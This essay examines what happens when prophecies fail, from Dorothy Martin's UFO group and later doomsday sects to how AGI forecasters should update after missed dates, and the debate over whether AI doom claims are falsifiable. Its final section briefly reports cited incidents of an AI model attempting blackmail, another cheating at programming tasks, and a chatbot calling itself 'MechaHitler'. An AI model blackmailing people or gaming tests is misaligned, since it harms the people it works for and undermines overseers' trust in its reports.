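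At least some members kept believing after they stopped recruiting. Kelly accepts that members kept their faith for a few days. His evidence suggests that Martin's lasted a little longer, because in Winnetka she was still insisting that aliens had been hiding among the spectators on Christmas Eve. A young follower there told Ray that the younger people felt let down. When Martin heard that the Laugheads had sold their house, she asked anxiously whether Charles had seemed to be "selling out".

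The psychologists also gave evidence that belief continued in January 1955, but some of their late information is hard to trust because of how they collected it. Riecken told members that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare their accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew, and then interviewed them. Members with doubts would have had to admit them to a supposed emissary of the aliens.

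### What Martin and the Laugheads said later

The main evidence that Martin "recanted" is an interview she gave in 1955 to Gray Barker, editor of the UFO magazine *The Saucerian*. She told him she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Charles Laughead said in the same article, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, even with messages from extraterrestrials, and cited the New Testament in support.

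"Recanted" is a strong word for what The Debrief describes as more nuanced than an admission of error, and the quotations support that description. Martin denied to Barker that she had ever held the literal belief, rather than admitting she had been wrong, though she had repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet a saucer. Laughead clearly reinterpreted the prophecy. Kelly himself says that reinterpretation would count as belief surviving the prophecy's failure, so Laughead's remark is some evidence against Kelly, although "I think maybe" doesn't suggest that Laughead's conviction had grown.

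The interview is more damaging to the psychologists. They published their book the year after the interview appeared, and wrote that Martin and the Laugheads had come through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting". Kelly points out that anyone could have bought the magazine or written to the people concerned. But he also calls Martin's disavowal immediate, and a 1955 magazine interview cannot show that it was.

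Kelly's remaining evidence is mostly the lack of later attempts to defend or promote the prediction. Martin took the name Sister Thedra, gathered new followers and went on channelling messages until her death in 1992. Those followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly finds no defence of the 1954 prediction or the Christmas message in them. A later practitioner who had attended one of her gatherings in 1986 told him she knew nothing of the episode. When Lillian Laughead published an article in a magazine on UFOs and the occult in February 1955, she wrote about alien footprints rather than the prediction.

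This is good evidence that they did not spend their lives promoting the failed prophecy, as the founders of a lasting movement might have done. Because people stop mentioning embarrassing episodes for many reasons, and the magazine may have accepted Lillian's article before the flood date, it is weak evidence of what they privately believed. Kelly acknowledges finding no record of either Laughead formally recanting.

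Martin and the Laugheads kept their wider belief in alien contact, and they later studied psychic messages together in Latin America. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, thinks Kelly should have given this more weight. He told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting "seems a bit narrow" and that their commitment to UFO belief deepened despite the failure. Gulyas has long had concerns about the infiltration and accepts that the study had ethical problems, but he doesn't think its flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly supposes.

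Kelly answers the point about UFOs with the psychologists' own comparison of Martin's followers to the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844. The psychologists argued that the Millerites should have given up the beliefs particular to their sect when he didn't, but never that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, Martin's followers could stop believing in the flood and still believe in flying saucers, as many people who had never heard of her did. In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, which the psychologists took as a sign of lasting faith even though the prediction came from a rival medium in Detroit who had at times cast doubt on Martin's.

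This is convincing about the prophecy itself, but Gulyas makes a different claim, that its failure left the Laugheads more committed to the wider belief than before. Dissonance might explain that change if it happened, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did. Before they met Martin, the Laugheads had already pressed their ideas on students, and Charles had lost his job over it, so their later travels may only show that they remained as devoted as before.

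Dissonance researchers have also objected to judging the theory by the group's collapse. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones in reply to a New Yorker article on the controversy, argues that the original theory never predicted that stronger belief would last forever. The column also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians reported stronger belief in Jesus's divinity after accepting an article that denied he was the son of God.

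A short-lived effect would be consistent with the theory, but the psychologists also used Martin's group to help explain movements that had lasted for years or, in the case of Christianity, for two millennia. A few days of telephone calls and carols can't explain why a movement lasts that long. This problem was clear even without the archive. A writer for Discover noted that the group broke up within weeks and saw little sign that most followers kept believing for more than a few days, though Martin herself seemed "genuinely unfazed".

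### Whether the psychologists knew, and the discussion on LessWrong

Kelly accuses the psychologists of deliberate deception. His best evidence concerns a sealed box of Martin's prophecies. In the book, a believer called "Mark" has the box and wants some of his own papers from it, but will not risk breaking the seal. The psychologists presented this as an example of faith surviving the failed prophecy. But according to the psychologists' own notes, Riecken had examined the box, bound it with a magical "Seal of Protection" and handed it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers. If the notes are right, Riecken must have known that the published story was false.

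The evidence on recruiting is less clear, because researchers who expect two phases can sort ambiguous visits into them without lying. Kelly is not quite consistent here. He writes that "history is silent" on whether any of the three still believed their theory when they published, but a few paragraphs later he writes that their notes leave no option but to conclude that the misrepresentations were intentional.

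When Jacobine posted the abstract of Kelly's article on LessWrong, a forum central to the AI risk community, a commenter had the same doubt. The commenter saw evidence that the psychologists had interfered more than they admitted, but little evidence that they knew their main claims were false. The commenter suspected Kelly of exaggerating how much the book differed from reality, but acknowledged having read neither the book nor the documents.

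Another problem raised in the thread concerns Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which uses *When Prophecy Fails* as a source. The essay argues that a group can become more extreme after a setback because its moderates leave. That could still happen in other groups, but only if a core of believers stays together, and Martin's group is a bad example if hardly anyone stayed.

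The same commenter called Kelly's critique "kinda self-defeating." The psychologists, the commenter argued, had made a bold prediction that failed. If Kelly is right, they responded by distorting the evidence and winning the world over to their theory, which is how they said believers behave.

A reply gave three differences between the psychologists and the cult members. A few authors fabricating evidence to advance their careers is different from a large number of people staying in a doomsday cult. Anyone can see that a flood has not happened, whereas checking a psychological theory takes research. And as the replier understood it, the psychologists had changed their minds in response to the evidence, then published what they knew to be false because it benefited them. The commenter conceded that this was fair and said they had only found the parallels striking.

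The last of these differences matters most, and it depends on the charge of deliberate deception that the commenter doubted. People who privately accept that they were wrong and lie about it are protecting their careers, and dissonance theory isn't needed to explain that. If the psychologists sincerely misread what they saw, they would look more like the believers they described. Even then, *When Prophecy Fails* would illustrate only how people defend a theory they are attached to. It would not show that the failure strengthened the psychologists' belief, because nobody recorded how confident they were before December 1954.

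## What other groups did when a predicted date passed

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter's opening chapter, included in Jon Stone's anthology *Expecting Armageddon* (2013), also describes older movements that set a date and, in the psychologists' view, became more active when it passed. Their best example is the Anabaptists, radical Protestants who expected the world to end in 1533. After that year, the group sent out missionaries for the first time, and one preacher in Amsterdam baptised a hundred people in one day.

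The history that the psychologists quoted suggests another reason for this. The Anabaptists had stopped baptising people for two years, and the pause was nearly over when a new leader took charge. People who had been waiting for baptism may well have come forward then whether or not the prophecy had failed. There is less evidence for the other examples. The psychologists admitted that there was "scant information" about what followed in 1648, when Sabbatai Zevi told a small circle of disciples that he was the Jewish Messiah and no miracles came. They had also picked the clearest examples they could find, so the examples show at most that the pattern sometimes occurs.

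Studies of more recent groups are better evidence, because researchers could question the members and in one case sat in the shelters with them.

### Recruiting after the date

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden's *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962) was the first attempt to repeat the 1956 result. They studied a Pentecostal church whose prophet, Mrs Shepard, seemed to foretell an imminent nuclear war. On 4 July about 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until Shepard told them to come out. According to Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the members had expected to receive miraculous healing powers after the war and to lead a worldwide evangelism campaign. Yet Hardyck and Braden found that the members made no effort to win converts afterwards, although they held a press conference and had many other opportunities.

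Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) had better access to the group they studied in *When The Bombs Drop*. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i faith. He had decided in prison that he was the returned Jesus, and he predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. The researchers joined the sect's activities a month before the predicted date, with Jensen's permission, and waited with believers in three shelters. They interviewed 41 followers over the next six months.

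They judged that the sect met all five conditions in the 1956 book. Members had run up large bills building shelters, and some had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. They had also recruited energetically for years, holding introductory meetings in their homes, practising public speaking and writing a manual on how to teach the faith.

After the date, the meetings stopped. On 16 May Jensen brought a box of his books to the first gathering since the failure and urged his followers to hand them out all over town, but nobody took any. They did hardly any teaching that summer. This is stronger evidence than the 1956 book offers, because the researchers knew how much recruiting the sect had done before. Recruiting had slowed in the two months before the date while members stocked their shelters, but it didn't recover when they had time again. By 1982 it had gradually resumed, mostly through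 people who had joined since the failure.

Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger group, and their publications pointed to several years for the end, including 1925 and 1975. Kelly's archival article cites two studies of the effects. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the movement's history found that failed predictions reduced its efforts to convert people. Richard Singelenberg, who studied Dutch Witnesses after 1975, also found that failure harmed recruiting.

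The best evidence on the other side concerns leaders. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) followed the Missoula sect through 20 failed dates. Jensen made the first two predictions, and his deputy, Neal Chase, made the other 18 in the 1990s, mostly about a nuclear bomb in New York. After each failure the two men sent press releases, sometimes as far as the Vatican, and urged their followers to use the extra time to recruit. Chase declared after several misses that the sect had "a 100 percent track record".

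That sounds like the behaviour the 1956 book predicted, but Jensen and Chase also sent out strident press releases before each date, so it isn't clear that their efforts increased. Jensen's own efforts in 1980 were modest. According to the earlier article, he issued one press release, wrote one letter that the local paper didn't print, and otherwise only answered reporters who called him. Leaders also have more to lose than followers when a prophecy fails, and part of their job is to speak to the public.

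### Why most of them did not recruit

Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons for their result. Outsiders had not mocked the Pentecostals much, so members felt little need to justify themselves. Members also supported one another so strongly that they didn't need converts. Balch and colleagues thought both explanations fitted the Missoula sect as well.

The first explanation may be wrong about the Pentecostals. Their dates match those of the Full Gospel Assembly in Benson, Arizona, which was probably the same church. Its members had built about 30 houses in the town, according to Time, and most had arrived within the previous six months. *Sect Members Hide From 'Prophesied' Nuclear Attack* reports that two days after they vanished, police with search warrants kicked in the back door of one house and found a trap door in a bedroom closet. If this was the same church, outsiders did not treat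 it as gently as the explanation requires.

Hardyck and Braden's explanation creates a problem for the theory. Support from fellow believers was already one of the five conditions for recruiting, but they added that believers with enough support don't need to recruit. Recruiting should therefore rise only in groups with a moderate amount of support, and nobody has said how much that is. A researcher who sees no recruiting could always conclude afterwards that the group had too little support or too much.

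Balch and colleagues gave more weight to what happened in the first hours. Most of Martin's followers were together in one house when her prophecy failed, and she soon gave them an explanation. The Pentecostals had an intercom between their shelters, so their leaders could answer doubts as they arose. Both groups then faced reporters together, and the researchers thought this would push people to act like believers whatever they felt. In Missoula the believers were in several shelters or at home, Jensen had no plan for contacting them, and they did not meet for more than two weeks. By then they were quarrelling over borrowed tools and open shelter doors.

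This is a sensible account of why the Missoula sect became demoralised. It doesn't explain why the Pentecostals, who had quick explanations and met the press as a group, didn't recruit either. The researchers had only three groups, which differed in many other ways, so they could have built several other explanations that fit.

Stone (2009) argues in *Prophecy and Dissonance* that scholars have reduced Festinger's theory to one test, whether believers recruit after a failure. Stone has a point, because a group that reinterprets its prophecy without recruiting still gives the broader theory some support. But Festinger and his colleagues chose the narrow test themselves when they wrote that their five conditions specify when "increased proselytizing would be expected". Without that test, the theory predicts little about what a group will do.

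### Whether believers stayed convinced

Accounts of the Pentecostals differ on whether they kept their belief. Balch and colleagues report that testimonies and interviews showed that members still believed firmly and thought war was imminent. Melton's summary agrees. Kelly's archival article says that Hardyck and Braden looked for "enduring conviction and proselytization" and did not find it. That might mean only that conviction and proselytization did not occur together, but readers could easily take it to mean that the belief collapsed. The two earlier summaries are more detailed and support the view that members kept *professing* the belief.

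Their private beliefs are harder to know. A few hours after they came out, Shepard asked the assembled church, "Did you have victory?" and everyone answered yes, but few people with doubts would have admitted it then. Thirty-two members, nearly a quarter of those who went in, had left the shelters early, and the most doubtful were probably among them.

Balch and colleagues distrust the Pentecostal evidence because Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. In Missoula, members' memories often differed from what Balch's team had seen. Some members took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. Others had presented themselves as true believers beforehand but later insisted that they had always been sceptical. An interviewer who first arrived in June would have had no earlier observations to check these accounts against.

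The researchers' own observations show that members lost confidence in the date. At 8:30 p.m. on 29 April, a large group left one shelter for a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen announced 7 May as the new date, but most members said they didn't believe it. When that date failed, he suggested 22 or 23 May, and he later admitted he had been "grasping at straws". His most popular excuse was that Noah had also made false predictions before the flood came.

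Later failures upset members less because they had invested less in the predictions. In 1986 Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would break up and pelt the earth with debris. Members talked about it eagerly but hardly prepared, and several said in advance that God might only be testing them. The morning after, they went to work as usual. By the 1990s one of Jensen's staunchest supporters was telling newcomers not to rely on Chase's predictions. In 1996 the researchers found just one member who still gave the dates much weight, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

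Balch and colleagues call this a culture of dissonance reduction, in which the group reused its excuses for one failure as disclaimers before the next. But ordinary learning explains much of this behaviour. People who had seen several dates fail reasonably expected the next one to fail too. Their continued belief in Jensen's mission is harder to defend on that evidence.

### Melton's case that outsiders misjudge the belief

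J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, argues that outsiders mistake a group's prediction for the foundation of its beliefs because it is the most striking thing about the group. They rejected the group's other ideas long ago, so a failed date looks to them like one more reason to leave. Members see the prediction as one part of a much larger set of ideas, rituals and friendships, which gives them many reasons to stay that the date doesn't affect.

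According to Melton, groups recover from a failed prediction through two processes. In spiritualization, members reinterpret the predicted event as having happened invisibly. In reaffirmation, they repair the group through prayer, singing, visits and mutual encouragement. In his view, members focus on one another at such times, which would explain why they neglect outsiders.

The Millerites show both processes. William Miller, a Baptist preacher, had persuaded an estimated 50,000 Americans that Christ was about to return, and the last of several dates was 22 October 1844. That night a group waited in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York. At dawn some went home in disappointment. Edson led the rest in prayer, then set out with them to comfort other believers nearby. On the way, he concluded that Christ had been due to enter the innermost room of the heavenly sanctuary that day, not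 to leave it for earth. This interpretation kept the date but replaced the predicted event with one that nobody on earth could check. It became a teaching of the Seventh-day Adventists.

Miller wrote, "I confess my error". Melton says that only a small minority did the same. Other Millerites set new dates, including 1854, and after each failure fewer people were willing to accept the next date.

Melton's second historical case also counts partly against his claim that within religious groups "prophecy seldom fails". In 1814 Joanna Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came and she soon died. George Turner kept most of her followers by teaching that God had taken Shiloh to heaven from the womb, which nobody could check. He then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost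 his authority when that prophecy failed. His rival John Wroe, who set no date, did better.

Melton's most recent example is the Universal Link, a loose network of spiritualists in Europe and America who expected an unmistakable sign involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967. A year later Nellie Cain, who ran a group in Michigan, was writing about a great outpouring of cosmic energy that most people had failed to understand. Melton saw no noticeable rise in recruiting. However, he relied on prominent members who were still writing, and people who quietly gave up in January 1968 would not have published anything about it.

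The Missoula sect supports Melton's main point better than his own cases do, because researchers observed the change as it happened. Members spoke less about bombs and more about living by Baha'i principles, which were over a hundred years old and did not depend on Jensen's calculations. But Melton also claims that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups, and the Missoula sect grew weaker.

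### Which groups lasted

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter wrote that by the spring of 1845 the Millerite movement had "virtually disappeared". Melton replied that there are several million Millerites today. Both could be largely right, since the movement could have lost nearly everyone in a few months and still left a small remnant that grew for a century. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) describes many Millerites leaving in disillusionment. It also cites scholars who blame failed predictions for the decline of the Ghost Dance among the Cherokee, whose prophets had predicted that a hailstorm would destroy the earth.

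Many in the Lubavitch Hasidic movement, a branch of Orthodox Judaism, expected their leader, Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson, to reveal himself as the Messiah, but he died in 1994. The movement survived but split over whether he was the Messiah. In one messianic congregation, members believe he is not dead, and some believe he is God. In *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails*, Dein (2001) uses the case to criticise dissonance theory, arguing that Festinger paid too little attention to the believers' own perspective.

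The congregation is an example of belief becoming more extreme after a failure. The movement's survival is less informative, because the movement had existed for two centuries before anyone expected Schneerson to be the Messiah. It had schools, synagogues and families whose lives did not depend on the claim. Schneerson also had not named a day on which an outsider could have declared him wrong.

In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*. He warned against relying on Martin's group, since so many of its members were covert researchers, and thought the psychologists had overrated recruiting. But he concluded that they were right to expect many groups to survive. Dawson and researchers who have taken up his approach point to four things that affect a group's chances:

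- how its beliefs have prepared members for what might happen
- what members did to get ready
- how quickly and thoroughly the leaders respond to the failure
- how much support the remaining believers have

The Pentecostals' intercom and Jensen's long silence fit this list well, but that is to be expected because the list is partly based on studies of these same groups. Testing the list properly would require rating new groups on the four points before their predicted dates and then seeing which ones lasted.

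### Counting the groups that disappeared

The list also depends on survival being common, which *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) disputes. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive because of survivorship bias, which here means judging all such groups by the ones that lasted long enough to be studied. A small group that disbanded after its date passed may have left no records, whereas a surviving church has archives, a building and members who answer letters.

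Suppose 100 groups each predict the end of the world. After their dates pass, 80 dissolve and 20 survive. A scholar later finds all 20 survivors but only 5 of the groups that dissolved. Because 20 of her 25 cases survived, she reports a survival rate of 80%, when the true rate is 20%. She has described every case correctly, so reading the 25 histories more carefully wouldn't fix the error, which comes from the 75 dissolved groups she didn't find.

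The size of the error depends on how many of the dissolved groups she finds.

| Dissolved groups found, out of 80 | Survivors found, out of 20 | Apparent survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |

She could correct the figure if she knew how easy dissolved groups are to find compared with survivors. Her apparent odds of survival are 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. If dissolved groups are one-sixteenth as easy to find, she divides the odds by 16 and gets 1 to 4, which is the true survival rate of 20%. If they are half as easy to find, the true odds are 2 to 1, and two-thirds of groups survive. The bias almost certainly exists, but nobody knows how large it is, so it can't by itself show that most groups dissolve.

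Kelly therefore re-examines the published cases, and argues that even among these the most common outcome is the end of the group. Kelly's archival article summarises part of this recount. Of five groups that Melton had used as examples of survival, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, the fate of one cannot be verified, and only one clearly survived. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although, according to his own source, it no longer existed.

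Martin's group is one of the five. In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) reject Kelly's charge that the psychologists committed deliberate misconduct, but even they accept that the psychologists distorted the case. Errors like these seriously weaken the older consensus, because Melton and Dawson wrote two of its most influential reviews.

Kelly also finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they base it on a personal revelation or on a leader who claims to be divine or psychic. A Millerite, for example, could decide that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust the book itself, while a follower of a medium whose spirits gave the wrong date has less left to trust.

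This is close to Melton's argument that a prediction is only one part of a wider belief, although Kelly and Melton disagree about how often groups survive. Size may also explain part of Kelly's finding. Movements that interpret the Bible tend to be larger because they can draw on millions of people who already accept it, and a large movement can lose most of its members and still exist. Kelly's finding would be more convincing if it held among groups of similar size.

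### What counts as survival

Much of the dispute turns on the definition. The Missoula sect survived or collapsed depending on the test that a researcher applies.

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation still exist? | 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere in 1994 | Survived |
| Do members still believe in Jensen? | Four known defectors in Missoula after six months, but nearly everyone lost in the other three states | Survived in one place |
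| Do members still take part? | 80 people at a gathering the night before the date, 36 on 16 May and 11 on 27 September | Close to collapse, then partly recovered |
| Do members still trust the dates? | One person in 1996 who gave them much weight | Collapsed |

Even these figures are open to doubt. Some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never been committed. The researchers learned about the other states from only eight interviews. In their 1997 account, they say that nobody defected for six months, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier report that only three believers remained in Colorado by the end of the summer.

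The first test is the right one for finding out whether failed prophecies destroy *organisations*. The 1956 theory is about people's beliefs, so the second and fourth tests are more relevant to it. Those two give different answers because people can keep believing in a leader after they stop believing his predictions. Melton tends to count a group as surviving if some believers keep a revised version of the faith. By that standard, a group that lost 90% of its members might still count as a success.

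The word "fatal" also implies that the failed prophecy caused the group to dissolve, which a count of dissolved groups can't establish. Small religious groups often dissolve without predicting anything. Kelly's archival article notes that local flying saucer clubs of the 1950s came and went, some lasting only a few months. If 80 out of 100 groups dissolved after a failed prophecy, but 60 out of 100 similar groups would have dissolved over the same period anyway, the failure would account for 20 of the 80. Nobody has compared groups that set a date with similar groups that didn't.

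The evidence is clearest on recruiting. None of the Pentecostals, Jensen's followers, the Jehovah's Witnesses or the Universal Link showed the rise in recruiting that the 1956 book predicted, and in at least two of the four groups recruiting fell. Four cases are few, however. Even if half of all such groups recruited more after a failure, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four did. Some groups may still react as the book predicted, but the record makes that a poor default assumption about any group whose date has passed, including people who forecast AI.

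The best evidence on whether groups survive a failed prediction comes from groups that researchers chose before the date, because the researchers could not have picked them for having lasted. Of the groups covered here, only Martin's group and Jensen's sect in Missoula clearly qualify. Martin's group broke up within weeks. Jensen's was still meeting 16 years later, with members who no longer expected his dates to come true.

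## When an AI forecast has failed, and how to tell revision from rationalization

Leland Jensen, a religious leader in Missoula, named the minute when nuclear war would begin, so he was clearly wrong once it passed. Most people who forecast AGI give a probability instead, and a 50% chance by a certain date is compatible with either outcome. A forecaster can still lose credibility if the date passes without AGI. How much she should lose depends on the probability she gave that outcome, compared with the probabilities rival forecasters gave it.

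### What a missed date should cost

Suppose that an observer is choosing between two models of AI progress and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The short-timeline model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the long-timeline model gives it 10%. Then 2030 ends without AGI. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the observer multiplies each model's starting probability by the chance it gave to what actually happened. The short-timeline model's share of the total is its new probability:

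(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%

Now replace the short-timeline model with a prophet who allowed only a 1% chance of a miss, again at even odds against the long-timeline model:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.005 / 0.455 ≈ 1%

The observer should still take the short-timeline model seriously but should have lost almost all trust in the prophet. People who say flatly that AGI will arrive by 2030 are in nearly the same position as the prophet, whatever they privately meant.

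The same arithmetic applies to people who expected too little. On their book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Someone who had given equal weight to the superforecasters' view and to a view that put the chance at 50% should afterwards give the superforecasters' view a weight of about 4%. Giving such a low probability to something that then happens is a much worse failure than missing a median. Critics who collect failed predictions usually list expected events that never happened, but a complete record would also include events that happened after people had all but ruled them out.

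AGI can arrive only once, so its arrival or absence can't show whether 50% was the right probability. Forecasters can be scored properly on many smaller questions. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2030 | Score if AGI does not arrive | Score if AGI arrives |
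|---|---|---|
| Long-timeline model, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Short-timeline model, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prophet, 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. She can never be badly wrong, but she also tells nobody anything. To get credit for knowing something, she has to move away from 50% on at least some questions, and then she can score worse than 0.25.

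### Why the median keeps moving back

A quiet year moves a forecaster's median back even if she has changed her mind about nothing, and this can go on indefinitely. Imagine that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.9 multiplied by itself *t* times. That chance falls to one half after

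*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

The forecaster's median date for AGI therefore stays 6.6 years away. At the start of 2027 it is in the middle of 2033, and five years later, if there is still no AGI, it is in the middle of 2038.

But this forecaster is certain of the rate, and nobody has good reason to be. A more realistic forecaster might think annual chances of 20% and 5% are equally likely. Each year without AGI is then evidence for the lower rate, because such a year is more likely if the annual chance is 5%.

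| Years that have passed without AGI | Probability that the 20% rate is right | Median, in years from then | Median date, starting in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | End of 2032 |
| 5 | 30% | 8.5 | Mid-2040 |
| 10 | 15% | 10.8 | Late 2047 |

In the first five years, her median date for AGI slips by seven and a half years. It should slip by more than the time that has passed, because she has learned that AGI is probably harder to build than she thought. If she were still saying "about six years" in 2037, she would be ignoring the evidence from ten quiet years, unless something else had suggested that AI was speeding up.

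So a median that recedes by exactly a year every year may be more suspicious than one that recedes faster. The calculation also shows when a series of misses becomes serious. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, there is a 50% chance that her median date will pass without AGI. If she sets a new median after each miss, the chance of missing two in a row is 25%, and the chance of missing five is about 3%. One miss is weak evidence against her method, but after five there would be little reason to trust her next median.

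### What a later date does to P(doom)

How far a missed timeline should lower a forecaster's P(doom) depends on whether the figure has a deadline. Suppose she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and thinks doom is 50% likely if it does. She then puts the chance of doom from AGI that arrives by 2035 at 40%. If slow progress persuades her to cut the chance of AGI by then to 60%, that figure falls to 30%, though she still thinks doom is 50% likely if AGI arrives.

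Her overall P(doom) may barely move, because AGI that doesn't arrive by 2035 may arrive later. Suppose that she puts the chance of AGI *ever* arriving at 95%, and thinks that later AGI would be slightly safer, with a 40% chance of doom, because researchers would have had longer to prepare. Her overall figure was 46%:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.46

After the revision it is 44%:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.44

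An outsider might take such a small change for stubbornness, but it follows from numbers she gave beforehand.

The chance of doom given AGI isn't completely independent of timelines. If a forecaster expected both early AGI and catastrophe because she thought AI would improve itself from weak to overwhelming in a few days, slow and steady progress would weaken her reason for both predictions. A forecaster who misses by a wide margin has also shown that she understands AI less well than she thought, which should make her less confident about how it will behave.

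More direct evidence would have to come from how AIs behave, such as whether training gives them the aims their developers intend and whether people can still correct them as they grow more capable. The dispute over whether the catastrophe claim is falsifiable is largely about whether anyone would accept such evidence before it was too late.

### The charge that nothing could refute the catastrophe claim

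The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is aimed at Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett and colleagues do not ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists, which they say would be unreasonable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AIs alien preferences, and that powerful AIs with such preferences would kill everyone.
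2. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, so the claim is credible only if it follows from a theory that has passed tests on existing AI.
3. The most natural prediction of such a theory is that people would catch existing AIs plotting against them. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever do.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies have trained the AIs to seem friendly.
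5. The two men didn't foresee today's language models, or that it would be easy to make them behave well. They have nevertheless said that each new development was compatible with their theory all along.
6. The theory therefore explains evidence only after the fact and cannot fail, which makes it "more theology than science".

The second premise is reasonable, and the fifth is a historical question about what Yudkowsky predicted and when. The main disagreement is over the third and fourth premises, and an example with numbers makes it easier to see. Suppose an observer gives the alien-preferences theory a 50% chance of being right and then sees that weak AIs behave well. If the theory made good behaviour 90% likely and its rival made it 99% likely, the theory's probability falls only to 48%. If the theory instead made good behaviour just 30% likely, its probability falls to 23%. Barnett and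 colleagues think the second calculation is closer to the truth, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the first is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of bad behaviour by AI models as evidence for their view. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheated at programming tasks, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say the cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts".

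It can be fair to treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. If bad behaviour has a 10% chance under the alien-preferences theory and a 1% chance under the rival, seeing it raises the theory's probability from 50% to 91%, while seeing good behaviour lowers it from 50% to about 48%. But it is inconsistent to treat bad behaviour as support for the theory and good behaviour as no evidence at all.

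The main weakness is the assumption that such incidents have only a 1% chance under the rival theory. As Barnett and colleagues point out, blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviors, so a machine trained on human writing might well pick them up without any alien preferences. If the chance is 8% instead, the same evidence raises the probability of the alien-preferences theory only to 56%.

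The charge of unfalsifiability also creates two problems for the critics who make it. First, a "human drives" theory could explain nearly everything an AI might do wrong, because almost any misconduct has a human precedent. Second, the critics also argue that the evidence contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares, citing how much more controllable AI became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If that evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, then the theory is falsifiable. It may still be wrong, or its defenders may be stubborn, but those are different complaints from unfalsifiability.

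Some defenders answer that a theory can be tested only against a rival. People who warned about AI made predictions that could be tested against the view that AGI was impossible or that AI would remain a passive tool, but few that could distinguish their view from that of optimists who expected equally powerful AI and a good outcome. This defense is fair, and the optimists have the same problem. But someone with few ways to distinguish her view from a rival's has little basis for the near-certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

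A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* similarly concedes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true. The commenter calls the book "weakly unfalsifiable", but only in the way that almost every book is.

### An outcome without a date

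Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can foresee the outcome without knowing when it will come. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes two of their examples. It is safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can predict the winning numbers, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can trace each molecule. The book's website adds the case of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions. When he warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

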